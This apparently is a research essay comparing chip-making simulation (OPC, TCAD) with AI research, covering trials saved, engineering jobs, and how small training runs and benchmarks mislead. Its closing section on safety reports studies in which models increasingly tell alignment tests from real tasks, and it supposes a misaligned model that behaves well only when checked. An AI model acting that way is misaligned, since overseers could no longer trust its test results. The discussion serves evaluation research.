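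Their demonstration also shows how easy it is to overcount the trials saved. The engineers simulated a small circuit that needs ten masks and more than 400 manufacturing steps, randomly varying the alignment between layers. Some of the simulated circuits had a short between power and ground. After the engineers adjusted the widths and lengths of the lines, the shorts disappeared in further simulations. Each virtual circuit took a separate run, but a real wafer carries many copies of a circuit, so the simulations may have saved only the one or two batches needed to reveal the same fault.

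None of these companies gives a count of wafers before and after. A single tool can also serve both uses. According to SemiWiki, Chris Mack, PROLITH's founder, observed that lithography simulation cuts costs by narrowing the options and also allows virtual experiments that would be hard to do in a factory.

### Which of the two do AI research tools resemble?

A simple test is what a laboratory would have done without the tool. The tool saved a trial if the laboratory would have run the experiment anyway, but if it would have given up on the idea or settled for something cruder, the tool let the laboratory attempt something it otherwise wouldn't have.

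The strongest argument that AI tools save trials starts from the fact that AI laboratories already run large numbers of training experiments, whereas nobody would have measured 6.4 billion edges. An AI system that finds a bug before a run starts saves the compute that the failed run would have used. One that recognises early that a run will fail saves the rest of that run's compute, and one that could reliably predict the result would save all of it. Because compute is scarce, laboratories have a strong reason to use such tools, and they can use the freed chips immediately for the next experiment.

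The strongest case that AI makes new work possible is in tasks that consist of a huge number of small decisions. A language model can read each document in a training set and decide whether to keep, discard or rewrite it. No staff could do this for billions of documents. Without the model, a laboratory would have used a few crude filters, much as the first OPC engineers used a few rules. As in OPC, the output goes into the product. Coding tools can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a researcher may now try an idea that would once have taken three months to program.

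The second case seems stronger for tools that write code or prepare data, because those tools don't predict how a training run will turn out. The first depends on how well AI systems can predict or choose experiments.

Whether a tool saves trials or makes new patterns possible matters for forecasts. Saving trials shortens a schedule, but a laboratory can't save more trials than it would have run. Making new patterns possible has no such limit and could well be worth more. Without OPC, some process nodes would have come years later or needed different machines. But this benefit doesn't translate simply into a speed-up. Correction software became dozens of times faster while development cycles, according to the Synopsys engineers, got a year longer. If AI tools mainly work like OPC, a laboratory might use them to build much better models while running more experiments than before, and a measured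 speed-up in coding would be little help in predicting how soon the next model arrives.

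## Did engineering jobs disappear, or move into simulation?

Simulation doesn't seem to have reduced the number of chip engineers. The number of OPC engineers rose steeply because the work grew faster than software improvements could speed it up. TCAD engineers took on more kinds of simulation, and some now build tools for colleagues who work with wafers. But the evidence is thin, because no chipmaker appears to publish how many OPC or TCAD engineers it employs, and most people describing the trend work for companies that sell simulation software.

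### Displacement, reallocation and expansion

Suppose a chipmaker has $W$ units of engineering work to do for a new process node, such as recipes to write or models to calibrate, and one engineer can do $P$ units in the time available. The number of engineers it needs is

$$H = \frac{W}{P}.$$

Better tools raise $P$, but what happens to jobs depends on $W$ as well.

If simulation displaced engineers, $P$ grew faster than $W$. Chipmakers would then have needed fewer people for each node, and their engineering staff would have shrunk unless they developed more nodes at once.

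If engineers moved into simulation, the total number of engineering jobs would have stayed about the same, but fewer engineers would have planned and measured wafer experiments, and more would have built simulators, run them and interpreted the output.

If the work expanded, $W$ outgrew $P$, so chipmakers hired more engineers even though each one got through more work than before.

A company might need fewer people to measure wafers, retrain some of its process engineers in simulation and double its OPC team, all at the same time. Its total headcount wouldn't show these separate changes, so the useful evidence is about particular jobs.

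### Twenty times as many masks

Engineering jobs grew most clearly in OPC. Over roughly two decades, the number of chip layers needing correction rose as much as tenfold. Multiple patterning often at least doubled the number of masks per layer, and the number of shapes on each mask roughly doubled with every node, so chipmakers hired many more OPC engineers to develop the recipes. This account comes from OPC software developers presenting a product meant to make those engineers more productive. They gave no headcounts, but the causes they listed are plausible because the growth in layers, masks and shapes follows from how newer chips are made.

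The causes don't all add equally to engineers' work. A recipe applies to every shape on its layer, so having more shapes mainly adds computation. If the number of shapes per mask doubles at each node, it grows 32-fold over five nodes, but no OPC team has grown that much. Engineers' work depends more on how many recipes they have to prepare. If there are ten times as many layers and each needs two masks instead of one, there are twenty times as many masks.

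Suppose a chipmaker starts with 50 OPC engineers, its recipe work grows twentyfold with the number of masks, and better software lets each engineer do ten times as much. It then needs

$$50 \times \frac{20}{10} = 100$$

engineers. The twentyfold growth is at the high end of what the developers described, and the tenfold gain in productivity is simply an assumption. But the example shows how a very effective tool can go along with a doubling of the staff who use it.

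Recipe work has also been hard to speed up. Engineers have usually had no standard method for choosing a recipe's initial settings. They often tune settings separately, or change one to fix a fault in a particular design without checking the effect on others. To adapt an old recipe to a new mask, they add special cases, which make the recipe harder to maintain. A good recipe therefore depends heavily on its writer's experience. Software suppliers have responded with ideas from programming, such as modules that engineers can reuse across recipes, and much of an OPC engineer's job now resembles software development.

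Calibration also took a lot of labour. *Method for Fast and Accurate Calibration of Litho Simulator* (2020) describes engineers who set up each measurement by hand, which typically limited them to about 60 per die (a single chip on the wafer). Making about 180 measurements across three dies could take several weeks for each layer. The people who corrected the masks and those who ran the microscopes often belonged to different departments, sometimes in different cities.

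Each measurement now takes far less work because of automation. For their 2026 study, NVIDIA and IMEC measured 1.46 million line widths, about 8,000 times as many as in one of those hand-made data sets. At three weeks per set, doing this by hand would have taken about 470 years. Nobody had ever employed people to make that many measurements by hand, so those years shouldn't be counted as jobs lost to automation.

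### What happened to TCAD engineers

*Device and process modeling* (Stettler, 2014) explains that Intel had placed simulation (TCAD) engineers inside its technology working groups since the company began. Simulation at Intel did not become a separate department that took over from the people running wafers. Over 20 years, the TCAD engineers increasingly simulated materials atom by atom and modelled defects. They also had to connect slow, physically rigorous methods to older, faster ones.

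Intel's job adverts give some idea of what these people do. *TCAD Software Research Engineer/Scientist* offers posts for developers, who build and maintain the simulators, and for applications engineers, who use them to help develop new processes. A later advert, *TCAD Research Engineer*, lists building simulation workflows, developing physical models and analysing problems in devices and manufacturing steps. The developers' jobs exist only because of simulation, while the applications engineers do some of the diagnosis that other engineers once did with wafers alone. The adverts don't show how many people Intel hired for these jobs, or whether it cut others.

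Guichard and colleagues say that the job has "exploded in complexity" since the early days of TCAD. Employers now expect one person to cover every kind of simulation, from quantum effects to components that use light, and to connect models that range in scale from atoms to whole systems. They also say that people with these skills are increasingly hard to recruit and that the existing workforce is already overstretched. Buehler-Garcia warned at a 2026 conference that a shortage of engineers could put shorter schedules at risk in chip development generally.

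Their employers, Silvaco and Synopsys, sell software that lets a few experts do more, and a shortage of experts helps sell it. But the customers hire simulation engineers themselves, so they would know if these engineers were easy to find. The reports are decent evidence that simulation engineers haven't lost their jobs, but much weaker evidence about everyone else, since a company can struggle to find people who understand quantum transport while laying off people who measured wafers.

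It's also unlikely that most process engineers moved into simulation. TCAD remained a specialised tool for a small group at each chipmaker, and that group could not have absorbed the thousands of people who work on new processes. Most process engineers kept working with wafers and asked the TCAD group for predictions.

Newer tools may change that division of labour. Semiconductor Engineering describes an approach in which a TCAD expert builds and calibrates a simulation workflow, runs it across a wide range of conditions and trains an AI model on the results. Process engineers can then change a setting and see the predicted effect immediately, without learning to use the simulator. The expert no longer has to set up a simulation for every question, but does have to choose the AI model's architecture, test it and update it as wafer data arrive. Process engineers take on some of the simulation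 work without having to change jobs. The article promotes a Synopsys product and gives no figures for how many experts or hours a chipmaker saves.

### What company totals can and can't show

TSMC's research and development (R&D) has grown a lot, but its published figures don't show how much of the growth involved simulation. TSMC's *Operational Highlights* for 2013 reports that R&D staff rose 11% and R&D spending rose 19%, from NT$40.4 billion to NT$48.1 billion. In 2019, according to Taiwan News, the company had 6,534 people in R&D, 5% more than a year earlier, while spending rose 4%. insideHPC's *TSMC Open R&D Center* (2023) reports that the company's new research centre would hold more than 7,000 staff. That number isn't directly comparable with the 2019 figure because it covers only one site, and TSMC also does R&D at its individual factories.

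The record of R&D spending is more complete. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion in 2025, about five times as much as in 2013 before adjusting for inflation. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* describes 3.6-fold growth in dollars over a decade, but its figures are $2.2 billion for 2016 and $7.9 billion for 2025, which are nine years apart.

TSMC had about four process generations under development in both 2013 and 2025. In 2013, it was bringing 20 nm into production, preparing 16 nm to follow, developing 10 nm and starting on 7 nm. In 2025, it brought 2 nm into production, developed A14 and A16 (counted separately here, although it builds on the 2 nm process), and explored what would come after them. With five times the budget in 2025, TSMC was probably spending much more on each generation, which fits an expansion of engineering work better than displacement.

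Spending is a poor measure of jobs. In 2019 TSMC spent about $450,000 for each R&D employee. Pay was probably well under half of that, with the rest going to costs such as test wafers, equipment and computing. Part of the growth in spending also went to advanced packaging, memory and other technologies that have little to do with OPC. TSMC's breakdown of staff by job type is too broad to show how many work on OPC. At the end of 2022, it classed 35,189 of its 73,090 employees as "professionals", a category that presumably includes accountants as well as OPC engineers.

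### The researchers behind Moore's law

Economists have estimated the research effort of the whole industry over a much longer period. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips in the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. They divided companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers, and then applied the relation

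$$\text{growth in density} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

Transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

Simulation can make engineers more productive at a task even as each node requires more of them. In the OPC example above, each engineer does ten times as much recipe work and the company needs twice as many engineers to deliver one node, so productivity per node halves even though productivity per recipe rises tenfold. An 18-fold rise in researchers is therefore compatible with powerful tools. If tools of all kinds doubled the work each researcher could do, the work behind each doubling of density must have grown 36-fold.

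The estimate can't show whether computers displaced people, because it is based on spending. If a company cut its engineering payroll by $10 million and spent the money on research computing, its estimated number of effective researchers would stay the same. The 18-fold increase in effective researchers shows that the industry's total research effort grew, but that total includes spending on machines and wafers as well as people.

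### Chip verification, where someone did count

There is better data on verification engineers, who work in a related profession. Before a chip design goes to the factory, they check that it will work as its designers intended, mostly by simulating it. They depend on computing at least as much as OPC engineers do, and their tools have improved for decades.

The Wilson Research Group has surveyed chip projects about every two years for Mentor Graphics, a software company now called Siemens EDA. Between 2007 and 2016, the average peak number of verification engineers per project grew by about 10% a year, compared with less than 4% for design engineers. At those rates, a project would have about 2.4 times as many verification engineers and 1.4 times as many design engineers after nine years. Verification engineers spent more of their time on debugging, which means finding out why a simulated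 design doesn't work as intended, than on any other task.

These surveys count engineers per project, so an increase in the number of projects can't by itself explain the growth. They also separate the people who check designs from the people who create them, which TSMC's totals don't do. Most likely, larger designs had many more ways to go wrong, and faster simulation exposed more faults for someone to investigate. The sponsor sells verification software, and respondents may have differed between surveys, but neither easily explains such a large difference between two groups on the same projects.

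The parallel with verification engineers supports the view that simulation expanded engineering jobs in optical proximity correction (OPC). It gives less support to the same view of process engineering jobs, because a process engineer still has to wait for wafers, while a verification engineer can test a design thousands of times without making anything.

### Could the tools have saved labour anyway?

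Simulation may have saved labour even at companies whose engineering staff grew. The saving is the difference between the number of engineers a company has and the number it would have had without simulation, and nobody can observe the second number.

Whether the tools in the OPC example added or saved jobs depends on what the company would have done without them. It went from 50 engineers to 100 while doing twenty times the work. At the old productivity, that work would have required 1,000 engineers, so by that measure the tools saved 900 jobs' worth of labour. But no chipmaker would have hired 1,000 people to write OPC recipes. Without better tools, the company would more likely have kept the 50, corrected fewer layers and accepted a looser pattern, in which case the tools added 50 jobs.

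Better tools can themselves create work, since a company will correct more layers if each one costs less. Suppose that every 1% rise in productivity leads the company to take on $\varepsilon$ percent more work. Then $W$ grows in proportion to $P^{\varepsilon}$, and

$$H \propto P^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

Better tools reduce the number of jobs when $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and increase it when $\varepsilon$ is above 1. If the tools caused all the extra work in the example, $10^{\varepsilon - 1} = 2$, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 1.3. The true $\varepsilon$ for OPC is probably lower, because smaller patterns would have needed more correction even if the tools had not improved. Total headcount at a chipmaker or an AI laboratory doesn't show how much of the extra work the tools caused and how much would have been needed anyway.

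The most useful data would be engineers' hours per finished recipe, broken down by task, at one company over several nodes. They would show whether the labour for each recipe fell and which parts of it remained. Comparing these hours for two teams on the same node would be even more informative if one team had received a new tool a year before the other. Chipmakers probably have much of this information in their project records but have little reason to publish it.

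Whether jobs were displaced also depends on what happened to the people who planned, processed and measured test wafers. The engineers in the 2008 TCAD survey reported running about 28% fewer trials in their successful projects. That could have reduced the need for technicians or let the same technicians handle more projects. Without staffing figures by job, some displacement remains possible, even though the engineering workforce as a whole clearly grew.

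### Agents for the work that was left

Earlier OPC software took over the repetitive work of moving edges and predicting the print. Engineers still had to choose a model, collect measurements for it, calibrate it and decide whether to trust it. New software agents are designed to do these tasks.

Buehler-Garcia presented a design in which five AI agents produce a lithography model. They start from information about the process, the chip layout, microscope measurements and the engineers' goals for the model. One agent plans the work. Another checks and cleans the measurements and proposes new ones where they are lacking. A third decides which physical effects the model should include, a fourth calibrates it, and a fifth assesses how well it predicts and how long it takes to run. The agents repeat this work until the model is good enough, which takes 12 to 48 cycles. They can draw on earlier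 models and on the methods that experienced engineers prefer, which is the kind of knowledge that made recipe and model building so dependent on individuals. Engineers can inspect the work along the way.

If the agents work well, they should save more engineering labour than faster processors did, because processors mainly shortened the wait for results. There is little evidence yet of how well they work. Buehler-Garcia reports a sevenfold gain in productivity for tuning mask recipes with AI, but this is one of a set of selected examples from Synopsys, and the presentation doesn't define productivity or attribute the gain to the five agents. Suppose the figure is right and tuning takes up half of an OPC engineer's time. The other half takes as long as before, so the engineer gets through

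$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/7} = 1.75$$

times as much work. If the next node brought twice as many recipes, the company would still need 14% more engineers.

Machine learning could save much less of an engineer's own time in TCAD calibration than it saves in calendar time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Applying Machine Learning To Accelerate TCAD Calibration* calls manual calibration labour-intensive and says that machine learning cuts one to two weeks of work to about a day. In the manual method, an engineer runs hundreds of simulations one after another, which the article says takes hundreds of hours. Two weeks contain 336 hours, of which an engineer might work 80, so for most of that time the computer must be running unattended, overnight and at weekends. With machine learning, the engineer runs a set of simulations in advance and uses them to train a fast substitute for the simulator, which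 then evaluates each new set of parameters in milliseconds.

New uses for the models could absorb any labour the agents save, because each additional physical effect requires another model that an engineer or an agent has to calibrate. Lithography models already cover effects such as mask thickness and the random behaviour of the resist in EUV printing, and Synopsys now wants to include mechanical stress and heat. In one of its examples, stress distorts a trench in the finished structure, and engineers compensate by changing the mask.

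The agents also can't produce their own measurements. When an agent flags the data as inadequate, somebody has to put a wafer under a microscope, and if no suitable wafer exists, the factory has to make one.

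## What changes when the experiment is itself a computation?

When engineers simulate an etching step, the computer predicts what will happen in a plasma chamber, so they have to calibrate the simulator against real wafers. Training an AI model happens in the computer, so the run produces the result itself, which doesn't need to be calibrated against an outside process.

Because AI experiments are themselves computations, researchers avoid the months of waiting for wafers and the errors that come from modelling physics imperfectly. But chipmakers used cheap computing to save wafers and factory time, which were scarcer, whereas in AI research computing is the scarce input. A laboratory that buys more computing can run more experiments, but the extra computing doesn't replace any.

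A training run also gives exact results only for one model of one size, on the tests that the researchers chose. Laboratories mostly want to know how a much larger model will perform, how useful it will be in practice and whether it will behave safely. They have to infer those answers from the run, and the inference can be wrong, much as a simulator can.

### Calibrating again for every node

According to the 2009 ITRS chapter, simulators lose their practical value without well-calibrated parameters, and engineers have to recalibrate TCAD tools for each technology generation. Each generation brings new materials, manufacturing conditions and dopants (the impurities that control how silicon conducts), so parameters that matched one generation's wafers may not match the next's.

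Fitting the parameters is slow and delicate. There are many of them, and a search that improves the fit in small steps can get stuck on values that fit better than nearby ones but aren't the best. Engineers may also lack some of the measurements they want. If they use a few measurements to infer something they can't easily observe, such as how dopants are spread through a transistor, millions of different answers may fit the data, so a simulator can agree with every wafer measured so far and still be wrong about the next one.

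Engineers don't always need exact predictions. When they study how random variation in manufacturing affects a chip, the simulator has to get the direction and size of each change in performance right, but an error in the absolute performance does little harm. AI researchers are often in a similar position, because they mainly need to know which of two options is better.

### Which problems faster computers can solve

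*Is there anything left to do in TCAD?* (Stanojević, Schanovsky and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's open problems into two classes. Algorithm-limited problems take too much computation to solve with current methods, but a faster algorithm, more powerful hardware or a simpler formulation could make them solvable. Data-limited problems might be solvable with existing methods if the properties of the material were known well enough, so at least part of the solution has to come from experiments.

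Their example of an algorithm-limited problem is the detailed simulation of electrons moving through a silicon transistor. Physicists have studied the relevant properties of silicon since the 1950s, so the main obstacle is computing, and a faster computer helps directly. Stanojević and colleagues, who work for the TCAD company Global TCAD Solutions, report that their solver handles a very thin nanowire transistor within 30 minutes but takes one to two days for a fin-shaped transistor of practical size. The amount of computation grows with roughly the fourth power of the channel's cross-sectional area, so doubling the area takes about 16 times as much computing.

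Simulation of molybdenum disulfide, a candidate to replace silicon in future transistors, is limited by data. The same simulation methods work with some modifications, but researchers don't agree on the parameters, especially those for how electrons interact with vibrations in the material. A computer a thousand times as fast could run the simulation with every proposed set of values, but that wouldn't show which set is right. Simulated and measured values for how easily electrons move through the material once differed widely. The gap has narrowed recently because experimenters improved their manufacturing and the insulating layers around the material.

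The result of a particular training run is purely algorithm-limited, because the researcher already has the complete program and all the data and only needs enough computing to run it. Predicting how customers will react to the finished model requires facts about the customers that the researcher lacks and that no amount of computing can supply.

### What AI research gains and what it pays for

An AI researcher can start the next run as soon as chips are free, instead of waiting months for a test batch. The researcher can also rerun the same code on the same data with only one change, whereas factory machines drift between batches.

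Repeated runs still differ a little, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that for some datasets, the accuracy of otherwise identical models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. If a new method beats the old one by one point in a single run, that may be luck. Researchers can check by repeating both runs several times, but this takes more compute.

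Faster chips also help AI research more than they help chipmaking, where faster simulation doesn't speed up the work on wafers. A chip that is twice as fast halves the time of an entire training run. Yudkowsky's 2008 calculation assumed that researchers' instruments would speed up along with their thinking. For AI research, that is roughly true when the gain comes from better chips, but not when it comes from more or cleverer AI researchers sharing the same chips, since each run then takes as long as before.

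Cost is where AI research is worse off. If a laboratory has a compute budget $B$ and each experiment costs $c$, it can run

$$n = \frac{B}{c}$$

experiments. For a process team, $B$ is a budget of wafers and factory time, and simulations barely touch it. For an AI laboratory, every trial comes out of $B$. Doubling the budget doubles $n$, and the laboratory can get more from a fixed budget only by making its experiments cheaper or choosing them better. AI agents that do research don't yet economise much. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, they train every run to its end, whereas a human researcher stops the runs that show no promise.

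The usual way to make experiments cheaper is to make them smaller. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how data teams at leading AI companies choose between candidate training datasets. Training a full-sized model on each would cost far too much, so the teams train small models and recommend the dataset that does best. These small runs are proxy experiments. They stand in for a large training run as a simulation stands in for processing a wafer, and they have their own reality gap.

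### How often a small run picks the right option

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, up to a billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets and tested them on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of datasets, they then checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. When the small models had 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of pairs.

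That is good value for the compute. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and the team used 100 tokens of text (words or parts of words) per parameter at every size. Cost therefore grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run costs about

$$0.15^2 = 2.25\%$$

as much as a billion-parameter run. Testing all 25 datasets at the small size costs a little over half of one large run. But the small models still get about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Those mistakes are cheap if the two datasets are nearly equal and expensive if they aren't, and the 80% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

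None of the eight methods tested for extrapolating a trend from several model sizes led to better choices of dataset than experiments at a single small size with the same compute. A finer measurement did help. A small model may get almost every question in a hard test wrong whatever its training data, so its score is a poor guide to the data's quality. But the probability it gives to the correct answer can rise before that answer becomes its first choice. With measurements of this kind, experiments using 0.01% of the large run's compute identified the better dataset more than 80% of the time on five well-known benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. Other benchmarks remained hard to predict at every size.

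Small runs can also mislead because of their settings. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. At one learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each training step, the original dataset won. At a slightly higher one, the version with fewer duplicates won. They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single step. In simplified form, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, by

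$$\Delta = -a\eta + b\eta^2.$$

The number $a$ measures how well the step's direction helps with the unseen text, and $b$ comes from the curvature of the loss in that direction. Both depend on the training data. Suppose dataset A has $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, while dataset B has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the loss falls by 0.26 with A and 0.19 with B. At $\eta = 0.5$ it falls by 0.50 with A and 0.75 with B, so the ranking reverses although only $\eta$ has changed.

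Wang and colleagues propose fixing this by training the small models with a tiny learning rate, at which the first term dominates. The small models then learn much less, but they rank the datasets better. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter model and a carefully tuned billion-parameter one rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both this study and *DataDecide* stop at about a billion parameters, far fewer than in the models that leading laboratories sell, so neither shows how reliable the rankings would be over a larger increase in model size.

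### A ranking that reverses

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times laboratories should repeat good training data when such data are scarce. In one experiment, they mixed 100 million tokens of formal mathematics and code with general web text, so that the scarce material always made up 80% of the training tokens. Repeating it 8 times gave a run of 1 billion tokens, and 16 times gave 2 billion. They measured the loss on mathematics and code that the model hadn't seen, where lower is better.

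| Model size (parameters) | Loss with 8 repetitions | Loss with 16 repetitions | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.795 | 0.788 | 16 |
| 80 million | 0.762 | 0.866 | 8 |
| 520 million | 0.843 | 1.367 | 8 |

A laboratory that tested only the smallest of these models would choose 16 repetitions. If it then used 16 on the largest, it would do twice as much training as with 8 and get a much worse model. Wang and Kanamori replicated the result at 520 million parameters. They trained six pairs of models, then six more pairs with new random starting values, and 8 repetitions gave the better model in all twelve comparisons.

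The size of the reversal depends on how each option's loss changes as the model grows. Call that change $\delta$, and let $m$ be the advantage of 16 repetitions in the small model. The advantage of 8 repetitions in the large model is then

$$G = \delta(16) - \delta(8) - m.$$

From 50 to 520 million parameters, the loss rises by 0.579 with 16 repetitions and by 0.048 with 8. The initial advantage of 16 was 0.007, so

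$$G = 0.579 - 0.048 - 0.007 = 0.524.$$

Repeating the small experiment a hundred times would give a more precise value of $m$ but no information about either $\delta$. The repeated experiment resembles a TCAD model that engineers have fitted closely to the last node's wafers.

Extrapolating from two small models doesn't necessarily work better than copying a setting from one. Of the repetition counts Wang and Kanamori tested, 12 was best at 35 million parameters and 16 at 50 million. Continuing that trend gives about 24 at 80 million. At that size, 24 repetitions gave a loss of 1.101, compared with 0.762 for 8, and also did worse than the 16 copied from the 50-million-parameter model.

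The effect was larger with a set of biomedical papers, where the best count fell from 48 in the smallest model to 8 in the largest. A laboratory that reused the count of 48 for the largest model would have used six times as many tokens and ended with a loss of 5.7 instead of 2.3.

Part of the reversal may arise because Wang and Kanamori used the same learning rate at every model size. Tuning it for each model could make the reversal smaller. But other work shows a similar pattern. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes mixing a small music dataset into general training data. With little compute, the best of the tested shares was 10%. It fell to 5% as training continued, and to 2% past 240 billion tokens, because models that saw more of the music overfitted to it.

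### Methods that gain or lose value with size

The same problem affects changes to the training method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the rules that decide how a model's parameters change at each step. The best alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice, trained faster than it did, but their advantage shrank as models grew, to only 1.1 times AdamW's speed at 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the bigger speed-ups reported earlier disappeared once every optimizer's settings were properly tuned. The rankings also changed during training, so a researcher who stopped the comparison early could have picked the wrong optimizer.

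A small test can also undervalue a good idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any estimate of the gap at modern sizes is an extrapolation. Still, a laboratory that judged the transformer only by the smallest runs would have missed most of its advantage.

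Gundlach and colleagues also found that four later improvements to the transformer, such as better ways to encode word order, gave about the same benefit at every size they tested, so a small proxy experiment is a reasonable guide to changes like these. Testing changes one at a time is less reliable. The gains from each change alone, including the move from the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all of them together gave 7.9-fold. Chipmakers have a similar problem when a change that works well in one manufacturing step spoils another.

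The best-documented case of small training runs giving wrong guidance for large ones concerns how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to study this and favored a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, and partly to not counting some of their parameters and to an unsuitable training schedule. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform almost equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge at larger ones. By 2023, using the corrected rule reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 3.7, although nobody knows how many laboratories had followed the mistaken one.

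### From a benchmark score to a useful model

Even a full-sized run shows only how well a model does on the tests used. In SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source software, and a fix succeeds if it passes the project's automated tests. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes by recent AI agents.

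METR warns that benchmark scores can exaggerate an agent's usefulness when nobody gives it feedback or works out how to get the best from it. That doesn't mean half of the agents' work was useless, since an agent could revise a rejected fix, as a human programmer usually can.

Differences between methods in the rejected share matter for research because they can make the benchmark rank methods incorrectly. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing fixes, the benchmark would overstate each model's usefulness but still rank the models correctly. Suppose instead that model A's fixes pass the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept half of those fixes, while model B's pass on 50% and maintainers accept 70%. A scores higher, but B solves 35% of the problems acceptably and A only 30%. A laboratory that ran thousands of experiments against the score would steadily select for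 passing tests rather than for producing fixes that maintainers accept.

### From good behaviour to safety

Safety is harder to measure, because researchers want to rule out behaviour that may be rare or may appear only in situations they can't safely create. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. It judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

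METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version also led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

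The measurements were consistent with the conclusion but gave it little support, because a well-behaved model and a misaligned one that behaves well during tests could produce the same results. TCAD engineers have a similar problem when several sets of parameters fit the same wafers, but wafers don't react to being measured, as a misaligned model might.

AI models might increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in a study published in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait for bad behaviour. This doesn't show that models can tell a test from real use, or that they would change their behaviour if they could. But a model that can spot a fake setting has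 one of the abilities it would need to behave well only when someone is checking.

### Can larger runs and better tests close the gaps?

For proxy experiments, these gaps are largely temporary, because laboratories can close them with larger runs and better tests. A small run stands in for a large one, so researchers with enough computing can always settle the question by doing the large run. They can often settle it with much less computing once they know why the small runs mislead.

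*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason short training runs can mislead researchers about how to mix data. The researchers wanted the best mixture of high-quality articles and ordinary web text for a model with 1.17 billion parameters. Runs one sixteenth as long as the real one gave a share of web text that was wrong by 85 percentage points. These short runs repeated the scarce articles far less often than the full run would. Suppose a laboratory has 100 million tokens of good text and the full run uses 1.6 billion tokens from it, so that the model sees each article 16 times. A run one sixteenth as long shows each article once. If the laboratory also keeps only a sixteenth of the articles, the model again sees each one 16 times. This correction reduced the error to 10 percentage points.

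Zhou and colleagues could also reach an error of 9 points without the correction, by extrapolating from two run lengths that together used 19% of the full run's tokens. Matching the repetitions therefore saved about two thirds of the tokens in the trials, which is useful but less dramatic than the fall from 85 to 10. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching them made the prediction from the shortest runs worse.

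Researchers have also recovered some of the gains that seemed to vanish with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjusted their settings correctly as the models grew. With a less suitable adjustment rule, one optimizer's speed-up fell below 1.1 times. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which starting training from smaller random values lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Two features of the model's design were masking the benefit, which returned when the researchers removed both.

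When nobody knows the cause, a laboratory can still use small runs to draw up a shortlist. Wang and Kanamori fitted the losses from three small sizes and kept three of seven repetition counts for testing in large models. The shortlist included the best of the seven on both datasets they tried. They estimate that the procedure would use 65.6% less compute than testing all seven at 520 million parameters, with the small runs using about 14% of the compute needed for the full set of tests and the shortlisted large runs about 21%. TSMC used TCAD the same way early in a node, to narrow the options before making wafers. The evidence for this rule is modest, though, because always testing 8, 12 and 32 repetitions would have found equally good models.

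Researchers can make these repairs only after noticing that the small runs were wrong. Matching repetitions does not correct a badly chosen learning rate, and a new method's effect may change with model size for other reasons. Laboratories therefore have to keep checking their proxy experiments as models and methods change, much as engineers recalibrate TCAD for each node. A laboratory training its largest model yet has no earlier run of that size to check against.

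Larger runs do little to close the gap between benchmarks and usefulness, because the missing information is about people. The problem is data-limited, to use a term that Stanojević and colleagues apply to TCAD. Better tests can help a great deal. For example, a laboratory could ask maintainers to review a sample of fixes and use their decisions to improve the automated tests. But better chips don't make the reviewers faster, so reviewing takes up a larger share of the schedule as everything else speeds up.

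For safety, computing can supply the number of tests but not their realism. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent task, the chance that it passes $n$ tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

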